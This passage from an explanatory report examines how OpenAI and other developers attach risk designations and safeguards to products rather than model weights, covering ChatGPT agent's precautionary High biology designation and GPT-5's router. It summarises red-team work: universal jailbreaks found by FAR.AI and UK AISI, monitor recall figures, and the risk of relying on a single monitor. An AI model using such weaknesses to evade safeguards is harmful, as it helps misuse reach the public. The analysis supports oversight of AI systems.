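# Risk designations and safeguards assigned per AI product rather than per model

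## What a risk designation is and what it can be attached to

A risk designation is an AI developer's decision to treat a release as having reached a dangerous level of ability in some domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. The decision triggers measures the developer has promised beforehand, which may include blocking certain answers, limiting who gets access, guarding the model more closely against theft, or holding the release back. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, each publish a framework of such promises.

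Most of the promises concern models, but the public uses products, and one model can be part of several products. In 2025 and 2026, developers attached some designations to a particular agent, coding tool or reasoning mode but not to closely related releases. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI put ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, in its High category for biology. Judging such a decision requires knowing what the company had promised and what kind of thing the promise covered.

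### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out the general form of an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release, or even further development, until they are. In the paper's simplest example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

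Karnofsky had worked on the idea since 2023 and had encouraged companies to adopt it. He argued that it appeals partly because people who expect dangerous models soon can accept the same promise as people who think they will never arrive. If the sceptics are right, companies will have to do little more than run tests.

He calls the level of ability that triggers the promise a tripwire, though "capability threshold" is now the more common term. In his fuller version of the weapons example, a developer whose model reaches the tripwire may deploy it only by methods and in environments where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even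 keep it.

Protection against theft has to apply to the model's weights, since anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing requests and run it anywhere, while preventing misuse depends on how people access the model, which can vary by product.

It is hard to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would give determined novices some basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a real weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run it. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test probably lacks the harder ability, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model has it, and the model may only have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky warns that a model that appears to lack the ability might show it if testers prompted it differently,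 fine-tuned it differently or gave it more tools. He says testers should therefore make a serious effort to get the best performance they can out of it. Because the tests are generally easier than the real task, he also suggests a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when the tests suggest the threshold is near, without waiting for clear proof.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even with no direct evidence that they had reached it. A precautionary designation of this kind means that the tests failed to clear the model, and it remains unknown whether the model could take a novice all the way to a weapon.

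Karnofsky's remark about tools raises a further problem. If a model can't do something dangerous by itself but can with a web browser and somewhere to run code, it isn't obvious whether the model has the capability or only the combination of model and tools does.

### Four things a designation can name

People can reach the same model through different routes, called surfaces, such as a chat app, an agent or a programming interface (API). For example, a mother planning a family holiday asks a chat app which Greek islands have direct flights. Her son hands the booking to an agent, which opens websites and fills in forms by itself. The father writes to the airline's help desk, where an automated assistant answers using a model the airline rents through an API. All three may be using the same weights, but the tools and instructions around the weights differ. The agent has a browser and may work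 for half an hour, while the airline has set its assistant to answer quickly and discuss only luggage.

Suppose the developer finds that something here has crossed a threshold. It could make a model-level designation, which attaches to the weights. The designation would then apply to the app, the agent, the help desk, and anything built later on the same weights.

It could instead designate a configuration, meaning the settings under which the weights run, such as how long the model reasons before answering, which tools it can use, and how many attempts it makes in parallel. The same weights might be over the threshold when the model browses for half an hour and under it when the model gives a quick reply about luggage.

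Or it could designate only a product, the booking agent, and not the chat app. But developers routinely put newer models into existing apps, and a designation that names the app doesn't settle whether it still applies after the model changes.

Finally, a developer could designate a launch, which has a date and may include several products or models. The designation then has to be reconsidered for anything the developer adds later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, is the safety report for a model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and so documented a new product as a supplement to the earlier launch. The card's opening calls Astra the company's first *model* at the Critical level, then discusses the safety of "this launch".

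Designations of a configuration, a product or a launch don't cover every use of the underlying weights, and all three can be called "product-level designations." They are an awkward fit for security controls, the protections against theft, because a thief who copies the weights behind the booking agent has also copied the weights behind the chat app.

Safeguards can vary by surface even when the model has a single designation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what happens when the company's automatic monitor interrupts a task. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the work continues, while over the API the task stops. Knowing what a designation is attached to is therefore not enough to determine what protection a given user has.

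### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI applies the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A capability reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

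For the two areas that matter most in the designations of 2025 and 2026, the definitions come to this:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, over and above what the tools of 2021 offered. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, on the level of the deadliest and most transmissible agents. Or someone can connect it to tools and equipment so that it completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human help. |
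| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the search for and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. | A model with tools finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and writes working exploits for them, with no human help. Or the model, given only a broad goal, plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. |

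The requirements differ slightly by area. For High capability in biology, OpenAI requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For High capability in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model does harm unprompted, before large-scale use by its own staff. For Critical capability, it also requires protections during development, regardless of its release plans. OpenAI had not yet worked out those protections when it wrote version 2, and it committed to halting further development of any model with Critical capability until it had.

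OpenAI's High threshold for biology is vague because it gives no figure for "meaningful" help. It could refer to a model that gets one novice in a thousand to a weapon or one that gets most of them there. Karnofsky's tripwire, a substantial chance of success, is also vague, but it at least concerns the outcome.

Both Critical definitions also mention tools, which matters more for what a designation attaches to. In biology, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" that let it do the rest, even if no product offers that connection. Read literally, this definition makes the capability depend on the weights and whatever equipment exists in the world, so a plain chat app would be running on a Critical model just as much as an automated laboratory would. The cybersecurity definition refers to a "tool-augmented model", which sounds more like a configuration.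 The High definitions mention only "the model", but OpenAI still uses tools in its tests.

### Which releases OpenAI tests

Section 3.2 of the framework sets out which releases OpenAI has to assess. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the associated risks. OpenAI gives as examples every frontier model that it plans to release externally and any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its staff use. Existing models are also covered if their deployment conditions change so much that the old reports no longer fit, such as when OpenAI enables fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant new features. So are incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output) with an unexpectedly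 large gain in capability.

In the holiday case, suppose that the chat app came first and that OpenAI's tests put it below High. The company then gives the model a browser and sells the result as a booking agent. Even if the weights have not changed, the agent may be in scope, either as an agentic system or as an old model with a significant new feature. If the agent reaches High in testing, it is natural to attach the designation to the agent, because that is what OpenAI assessed. The clause that brings such agents into scope is the framework's strongest basis for designating a product.

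Under the exception for existing Safeguards Reports, if a model is already designated High and its safeguards cover the relevant risks, another product on the same weights may need no new assessment. OpenAI can therefore leave a product untested either because it has no plausible chance of being dangerous or because it is dangerous and OpenAI has already addressed the danger, and the lack of an assessment alone isn't enough to tell which reason applies.

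OpenAI also addresses derived models in a footnote. If it distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has found to be below High, the result will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The framework contains no presumption either way for models derived from one above High. That case seems harder, because a small, fast model that learned from a dangerous one may or may not have kept the dangerous knowledge.

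The list of examples reflects how models had begun to change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2, explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule that applied only to new sets of weights would miss some of those improvements.

### How hard the tests push

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. Under section 3.1 of the framework, OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract from the model it is about to deploy. Its testers use the highest-capability tier of system settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The testers also use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds,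 which may mean preparing a separate variant. How much elicitation they do depends on the access that outsiders will have. If OpenAI meant to release the weights, for example, its testers should also fine-tune the model, as an attacker could.

Other companies have made similar commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists full elicitation among the elements that recur in company policies. Companies commit to this because, as Karnofsky explained, a test that doesn't draw out a model's full capabilities makes the model look safer than it is.

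Under the rule, testers assess the model in a different setup from the one in the product. Someone who uses the model family's chat app gets a model that refuses some requests, reasons for a few seconds and perhaps has no tools. The testers remove or raise these limits. A product can therefore receive a High designation for things that its ordinary users could never make it do. This is defensible because the people OpenAI is worried about are not ordinary users and will look for ways around the refusals.

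The rule's phrase "the highest-capability tier of system settings" might mean the highest tier that this product offers, or the highest at which these weights can run anywhere. OpenAI's reference to expected access favours the narrower reading, and its aim of finding the model's full capability favours the wider one. If a company sells one model in a fast version that barely reasons and a slow version that reasons at length, the fast version could receive the risk designation under the wider reading but not under the narrower one.

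Test results can become outdated. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, and it says it will reassess as techniques improve. The same product with the same weights could in principle cross a threshold months after launch because someone wrote a better scaffold.

### Who decides

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that suggest a release may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies. Scores alone don't determine the outcome, which OpenAI describes as a holistic judgment on all the evidence.

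A release over a threshold also has a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists how severe harm could occur *in that deployment*, the protection against each possibility, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends releasing, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of the release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides, so the people who apply the framework also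 determine its scope in those cases.

### "Model", "covered system" and "deployment"

OpenAI's framework is inconsistent about which of the four units it means. The thresholds describe what "the model" can do. The requirement to have safeguards at High applies to "covered systems". The scope clause applies to a "deployment", but a few lines later every "covered model" goes through the automated tests. The list of changes at the end refers to "covered launches". OpenAI does not define how these terms relate to each other.

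Most of this can sensibly be read as assigning the designation to the model's weights and varying only the protection by product. Thresholds and security controls concern models because capability belongs to the model. Risk depends on who can reach the model and how, so the safeguards against misuse and the final decision concern deployments. Karnofsky's example makes the same division.

OpenAI doesn't keep to this in its own usage. Section 3.1 refers to automated tests indicating that "a deployment may have reached a capability threshold", which attributes the capability to the deployment. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 as past examples. Operator, which works a web browser for its user, and deep research, which compiles reports from online sources,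 are agents. OpenAI was therefore already counting products as models before it made any of the designations at issue, and the framework allows it to designate either.

### Which version is in force

Version 2 still appears to be the current text in early December 2026, though OpenAI has published related documents. In May 2026 it released the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. At the release, OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document's upper two tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions, including their references to tools.

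OpenAI tailors safeguards to both a model's capability and its deployment. For models under the EU's AI Act, it also commits to updating a model's safety report if the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase the risk. Building a model into a new product could therefore reopen the assessment of the model itself.

OpenAI seems to be planning to revise its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment and to take better account of the environments in which models operate. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it described a separate ongoing effort to codify the safety documentation it wants before large training runs continue. Neither announcement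 changed the scope clause or the elicitation rule.

In between, on 1 September, OpenAI applied the existing thresholds to GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* links its mention of the "Preparedness Framework" to the April 2025 announcement. The post's version of the Critical test for cybersecurity omits "tool-augmented" from the description of a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws, although the opening summary still includes the phrase "with the right tools and access". The omission looks like a simplification for a general audience, and the post doesn't present it as an amendment. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level under the existing text.

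## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: an agent treated as High capability in biology

OpenAI first treated a release as High capability in biology on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. A month earlier, OpenAI had written in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors of our o3". OpenAI had released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in April 2025 and had rated it below High.

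### The agent and its model

In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3". It combined two earlier agents, Operator and deep research, so it could click through websites and write reports from many sources. OpenAI also gave it a terminal, where it could run code with limited network access, and connectors, which let it read a user's files in services such as Google Drive.

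OpenAI gave the agent's model its own training, for example to refuse dangerous biology requests and to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages, so the agent was more than o3 in a new interface. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), deep research similarly ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for browsing. OpenAI doesn't give the equivalent detail in the card for ChatGPT agent, so it is unclear how much its model's weights differed from o3's.

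OpenAI was also inconsistent about what it was designating. It decided to treat "this launch" as High, later wrote of "this release", and discussed the evidence about "this model". This hardly mattered in July 2025, because OpenAI was launching the model and the product together, but a designation of the launch might not have covered a later product built on the same weights. In a Fortune report, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, Nolan (2025) called the agent the first *product* that OpenAI had classed as High for biorisk. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI later called it the first *model* it had treated that way.

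### Why OpenAI called it High

As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High capability, though it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did so because the agent improved incrementally on earlier models that were "already on the cusp" of High. OpenAI argued that a series of such improvements can carry a model over the threshold, even if any one recent gain might look minor.

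OpenAI had already written in its February 2025 system card for deep research that several tests indicated its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future. It repeated the passage in April in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025).

The argument from small steps is a good reason not to compare each release only with the one before, since a developer that did so could keep finding no significant change until its models were well past the threshold. But the argument doesn't identify which step should trigger the designation. OpenAI could have used it to justify designating o3 in April, or could have waited for the release after the agent. Either there was evidence that the agent differed from o3 in a way that mattered, or OpenAI had decided that it had waited long enough.

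### How the agent did in biology

The agent scored close to o3 on OpenAI's own tests. The testers mostly used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse. This version scored no higher than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, although all of them, including the older GPT-4o, had already beaten the average human score of 40%. It was better than any earlier OpenAI model at fixing errors in laboratory protocols, but fell short of the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists. Every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert on questions about tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that is rarely written down, but none matched the experts' consensus.

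OpenAI also looked for signs of Critical capability. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether the model could help design a new threat. They found it could summarise the published literature well but added little of significance to existing resources, and they rated none of its attempts Critical.

The agent's browser made the scores harder to interpret, because a model with a browser may find a test's answers online. In April, OpenAI had reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol test, just above the median expert. By July it had done more to remove cases where the model found the answers online, and o3's score had fallen. This correction is right for testing whether a model can solve a problem with no public solution. However, a novice trying to make a *known* threat might get a lot of help from a model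 that is only very good at finding information.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found an improvement in that area. Eight members of its AI group tested the helpful-only agent by hand. They judged it better than o3 on tasks that benefit from searching and comparing several sources, and roughly level with o3 on other tasks. They also thought the improvement gave the agent some qualitatively new abilities that a malicious user would find particularly useful.

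For several of the tests, SecureBio picked hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and easy ones as a control. On SecureBio's virology test, the agent got the ten easy questions right and the fifteen hard ones wrong, much like o3. The clearest gain came on World-Class Biology, a benchmark that experienced biologists wrote to capture very rare expertise. SecureBio selected ten questions that require a thorough literature search and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

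Ten questions is a very small sample. An agent with o3's average success rate would get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio also deliberately chose questions that should favour an agent with good search, so the result is better evidence of where the agent had improved than of how much it would help with a whole project.

During two of SecureBio's other tests, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches, reasoning and code, and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, which may have involved the model as well as the product. If the weights were the same, the lower scores show that the agent's extra ability depended on its configuration.

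OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a subject expert on knowledge and troubleshooting questions but did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical glitches. This result does not fit well with the theory that the agent was dangerous because it could act.

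The experts expected the agent to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields the most, since they already have laboratory experience. An undergraduate who knew some biology would still need practical skills and judgment, and the agent still made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. OpenAI's High threshold concerns people with a basic relevant background, who resemble that undergraduate. The experts also worried about resourceful, persistent novices. These assessments are consistent with OpenAI's claim that it could not rule out High capability, but the agent differed only slightly from o3, mostly in being better at searching.

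### The novice study

OpenAI also gave the agent to people without training in biology. It first checked its method with experienced red-teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave, none of whom had a background in biosafety. A vendor then recruited contractors with backgrounds in other sciences, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each participant spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. One quiz was about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other was about anthrax. Participants could use search engines but no chatbot for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the other.

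| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The group sizes suggest that people who had the agent for one topic took the other quiz without it, so each row compares different people.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Judging by the confidence intervals, a d of 0.6 is about 13 percentage points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. A study of this size would probably detect a benefit that large, but it would miss a benefit half that size more often than not.

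The agent's users scored 5.8 points higher on abrin and 0.9 points lower on anthrax. A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures gives intervals of −3 to +15 points for the abrin difference and −13 to +11 points for the anthrax difference. The results are therefore compatible with both no help and a moderate amount of help from the agent.

OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than its benchmark of 0.6, got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, and concluded that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting. The data do count against a large effect, though only just for abrin. Failing to show that an effect is large doesn't show that it isn't, but the same one-sided test in the opposite direction gives p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. OpenAI went too far when it later cited the study as a test in which novices "were unable to gain significant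 uplift".

The study also can't show whether the model deserved its designation. OpenAI ran it to test the safeguards, and the participants used a pre-launch version of the public product, not the helpful-only model. If they got little help, the agent may have been unable to give it or the safeguards may have blocked it, and the High threshold concerns only the agent's ability. An hour is also very short, given that OpenAI thinks someone would have to use a model for weeks or months to cause severe harm.

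### Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement

OpenAI saw no reason for a designation in the other two areas. In cybersecurity, it compared the agent with o3 and o4-mini on a new set of hacking puzzles. With twelve attempts at each puzzle, the agent did slightly better at the university level and slightly worse at the school and professional levels. OpenAI also built two simulated computer networks for the models to break into. None of the three models succeeded unaided or with hints, but all did when OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. On software engineering and AI research tasks, the agent showed no improvement.

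The hacking comparison mainly used results with browsing switched off, because a model with browsing can look up published solutions. This excluded one of the tools that distinguished the product, but it probably made little difference. When OpenAI tested deep research earlier, it found that browsing no longer helped significantly with hacking puzzles once it excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online.

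### The safeguards

Because OpenAI had designated the launch High, it had to show that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It first worked with outside experts to identify how someone might use the agent to cause severe harm. The main route was the one in the High threshold, in which a novice makes and uses a known threat. The experts added a second, in which the agent directly helps people who already have expertise, and OpenAI prepared for that too. It expected an attacker on either route to need many successful requests over a long period, so it was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on a wide range of questions.

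OpenAI's first defence was refusal training, with other safeguards to handle unsafe responses that got through. It trained the model to refuse all help with weaponisation, and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, such as modifying a virus, which can serve vaccine research as well as weapons. The model could still give general scientific explanations. OpenAI then tested the model on difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs. The agent responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. On an adversarial sample resembling real traffic, the figures were 96.9% and 90.5%.

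OpenAI placed a two-stage automatic monitor around the model, and also used it for GPT-5 the following month. A fast classifier checked whether content concerned biology. If it did, a slower reasoning model classified the type of biological content and determined whether the user could see it. The monitor covered all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools, and final answers.

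For each stage, OpenAI reported recall (the share of relevant material the system catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). The classifier had 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision on a sample representing ordinary traffic. The reasoning model had 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision on a deliberately difficult set. OpenAI chose to favour recall and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block harmless uses.

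In June, Heidecke had told Axios that even 99% would not be enough, and that detection needed "near perfection". The monitor's recall of 83.8% was well below that, but the test set included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be much lower. An attacker would also have to get past the monitor repeatedly. However, a skilled attacker would look for the same kinds of difficult cases that OpenAI put in the set.

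OpenAI also scanned conversations for signs that someone was trying to build a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers could then ban the account, and in extreme cases OpenAI might notify the police. As a trial, it ran two days of red-teaming traffic through this process. Every active red-teamer was queued for human review, and the staff banned them all. OpenAI said it had measures against people who return with new accounts, but it published no results for them, and the threat of a ban deters people much less if they can return.

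To find weaknesses after launch, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten of the company's biological and chemical test questions (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). Researchers had to apply or be invited, and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The terms listed "ChatGPT agent only" as the model in scope, so a researcher who broke o3 in the same way could not collect the reward. In July 2026, OpenAI widened the scheme, announcing an ongoing private programme for its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards and doubling the top reward to $50,000 (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

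As the last part of the plan, OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in areas such as biodefence detailed answers on dual-use topics, while still blocking requests for weaponisation. The same High-capability agent could then have different safeguards for different users.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

Before the launch, 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs tried to get dangerous information out of the agent. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 for OpenAI to review, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed.

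FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks on the same problem. It found three vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some of the defences but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

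The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran four rounds of testing, starting with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. It found seven universal attacks that OpenAI could reproduce in early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but published the system card before the institute had tested the updated system.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a later account. By September, AISI had produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports and judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks of the full system still existed, but finding one now took sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings. Part of the defence was therefore that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing the search. AISI had been able to continue because OpenAI had switched off bans for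 AISI's testers and let them read the monitor's reasoning.

### What o3 and deep research already had

Much of this protection predated the High designation. OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report for o3 and o4-mini because they were below High, but it still trained them to refuse high-risk biological requests and gave them a reasoning monitor that could block replies about biological and chemical threats. OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had found in about a thousand hours of work. The monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7%. This figure is higher than the one for ChatGPT agent's monitor, but the test sets were different. OpenAI also noted that the o3 and o4-mini test did not include attackers who change their approach after being blocked.

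Deep research had fewer safeguards. In February, OpenAI had rated it Medium in biology, the highest rating a product could have after safeguards and still be released under the company's older framework. It had refusal training, general filters on disallowed content, and some monitoring for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By June, OpenAI reported that it had monitors for biological misuse on "all product surfaces with frontier models", and that initial versions of its full plan were running on o3 and many other current models.

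The designation therefore turned measures that OpenAI had already adopted by choice into a condition of release, and the company's Safety Advisory Group had to find that they reduced the risk sufficiently. ChatGPT agent also got its own bounty and stronger refusal training than o4-mini.

Assigning safeguards per product leaves a gap, because an attacker can choose which product to use. SecureBio had found o3 about as capable as the agent on tasks that did not depend on searching many sources. If o3's safeguards were easier to beat, a sensible attacker would have used o3 for those tasks, and the agent's extra safeguards would have done little good. OpenAI voluntarily gave o3 some of the same safeguards, which may have mattered as much as the agent's High designation.

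A High designation also requires security controls, and its effect on those is even harder to see. OpenAI's description of how it protects the agent's weights repeats, almost word for word, what it wrote in June about its protections in general. Perhaps these were already good enough and nothing needed to change, but OpenAI did not explicitly state in the card that it met its security standard for High.

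### Outside reactions

The press soon blurred the difference between a precaution and a finding. Nolan wrote in Fortune that the classification meant the model *could* give novices meaningful assistance, though she also reported OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that the risk was "very real" and that releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

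The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, welcomed the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its consultant Nikki Teran presented the precautionary classification as an example for other developers to follow and praised how much detail OpenAI had published. She was less sure how well the safeguards would work, and asked how they would withstand jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect a malicious user and intervene.

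OpenAI's September account of the work with AISI partly answers her question about jailbreaks. On access, OpenAI has since opened GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences research model, to selected developers and to government partners with approved public health and biodefence missions. GPT-Rosalind is a specialised model, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had described a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent.

The most detailed criticism came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) describes how companies used to argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, whereas OpenAI and others now accepted that their strongest models might have them and relied on safeguards to prevent harm. He thought OpenAI had published a reasonable plan against misuse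 and decent evidence that the safeguards were robust, though not a complete argument that the system was safe.

Stein-Perlman was more critical of OpenAI's security. OpenAI had said that it had sufficiently minimised the risk, but had not said which kinds of attacker it could keep out. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 on a scale of security levels that goes up to SL5. He thought SL3 was appropriate for models of this kind because criminals might steal and publish the weights. He also thought theft was a much bigger problem than misuse through a company's own products, which most of OpenAI's published evidence addressed.

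He also objected that OpenAI had never shown that o3-pro, a version of o3 from the generation before ChatGPT agent, lacked dangerous biological capabilities, as the company claimed. OpenAI had not designated o3-pro as High capability. If he was right, OpenAI should have applied the precautionary reasoning it used for the agent in July to its earlier models too.

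## GPT-5, August 2025: the reasoning model designated, the fast model not

On 7 August 2025, three weeks after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made its second High designation in biology. The name GPT-5 covered several models, and OpenAI applied the designation to only one of them.

### One name, several models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system with a fast model (gpt-5-main) that answers most questions, a reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) for harder problems, and a router that decides which model gets each query. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request from the user, so adding "think hard about this" can send a question to gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often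 the answers were correct.

Once a user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model takes over. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) lists launch limits of ten messages every five hours for free accounts and 80 every three hours for Plus subscribers.

The name referred to something different in the API, where "gpt-5" was the reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025). Developers could turn its reasoning down to a minimal setting, but OpenAI notes that even then it is "a different model than the non-reasoning model in ChatGPT". The fast model was available as gpt-5-chat-latest.

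OpenAI treated gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking as separate models, listing GPT-4o as the predecessor of the fast model and o3 as the predecessor of the reasoning model. It didn't disclose whether the two share an early stage of training. GPT-5 is an example of one product in which the designation applied to some answers and not others, rather than one set of weights with two ratings. Whether it applied depended on which model answered, and the router usually made that choice for the user.

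*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that the company's presentation of GPT-5 "deliberately makes the definition of model unclear" because it folds routing, safety training and reasoning options into what the public thinks of as the model. "Deliberately" seems too strong, since OpenAI gave each model its own label in the system card. But OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), did present GPT-5 as "a unified system".

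### What OpenAI designated

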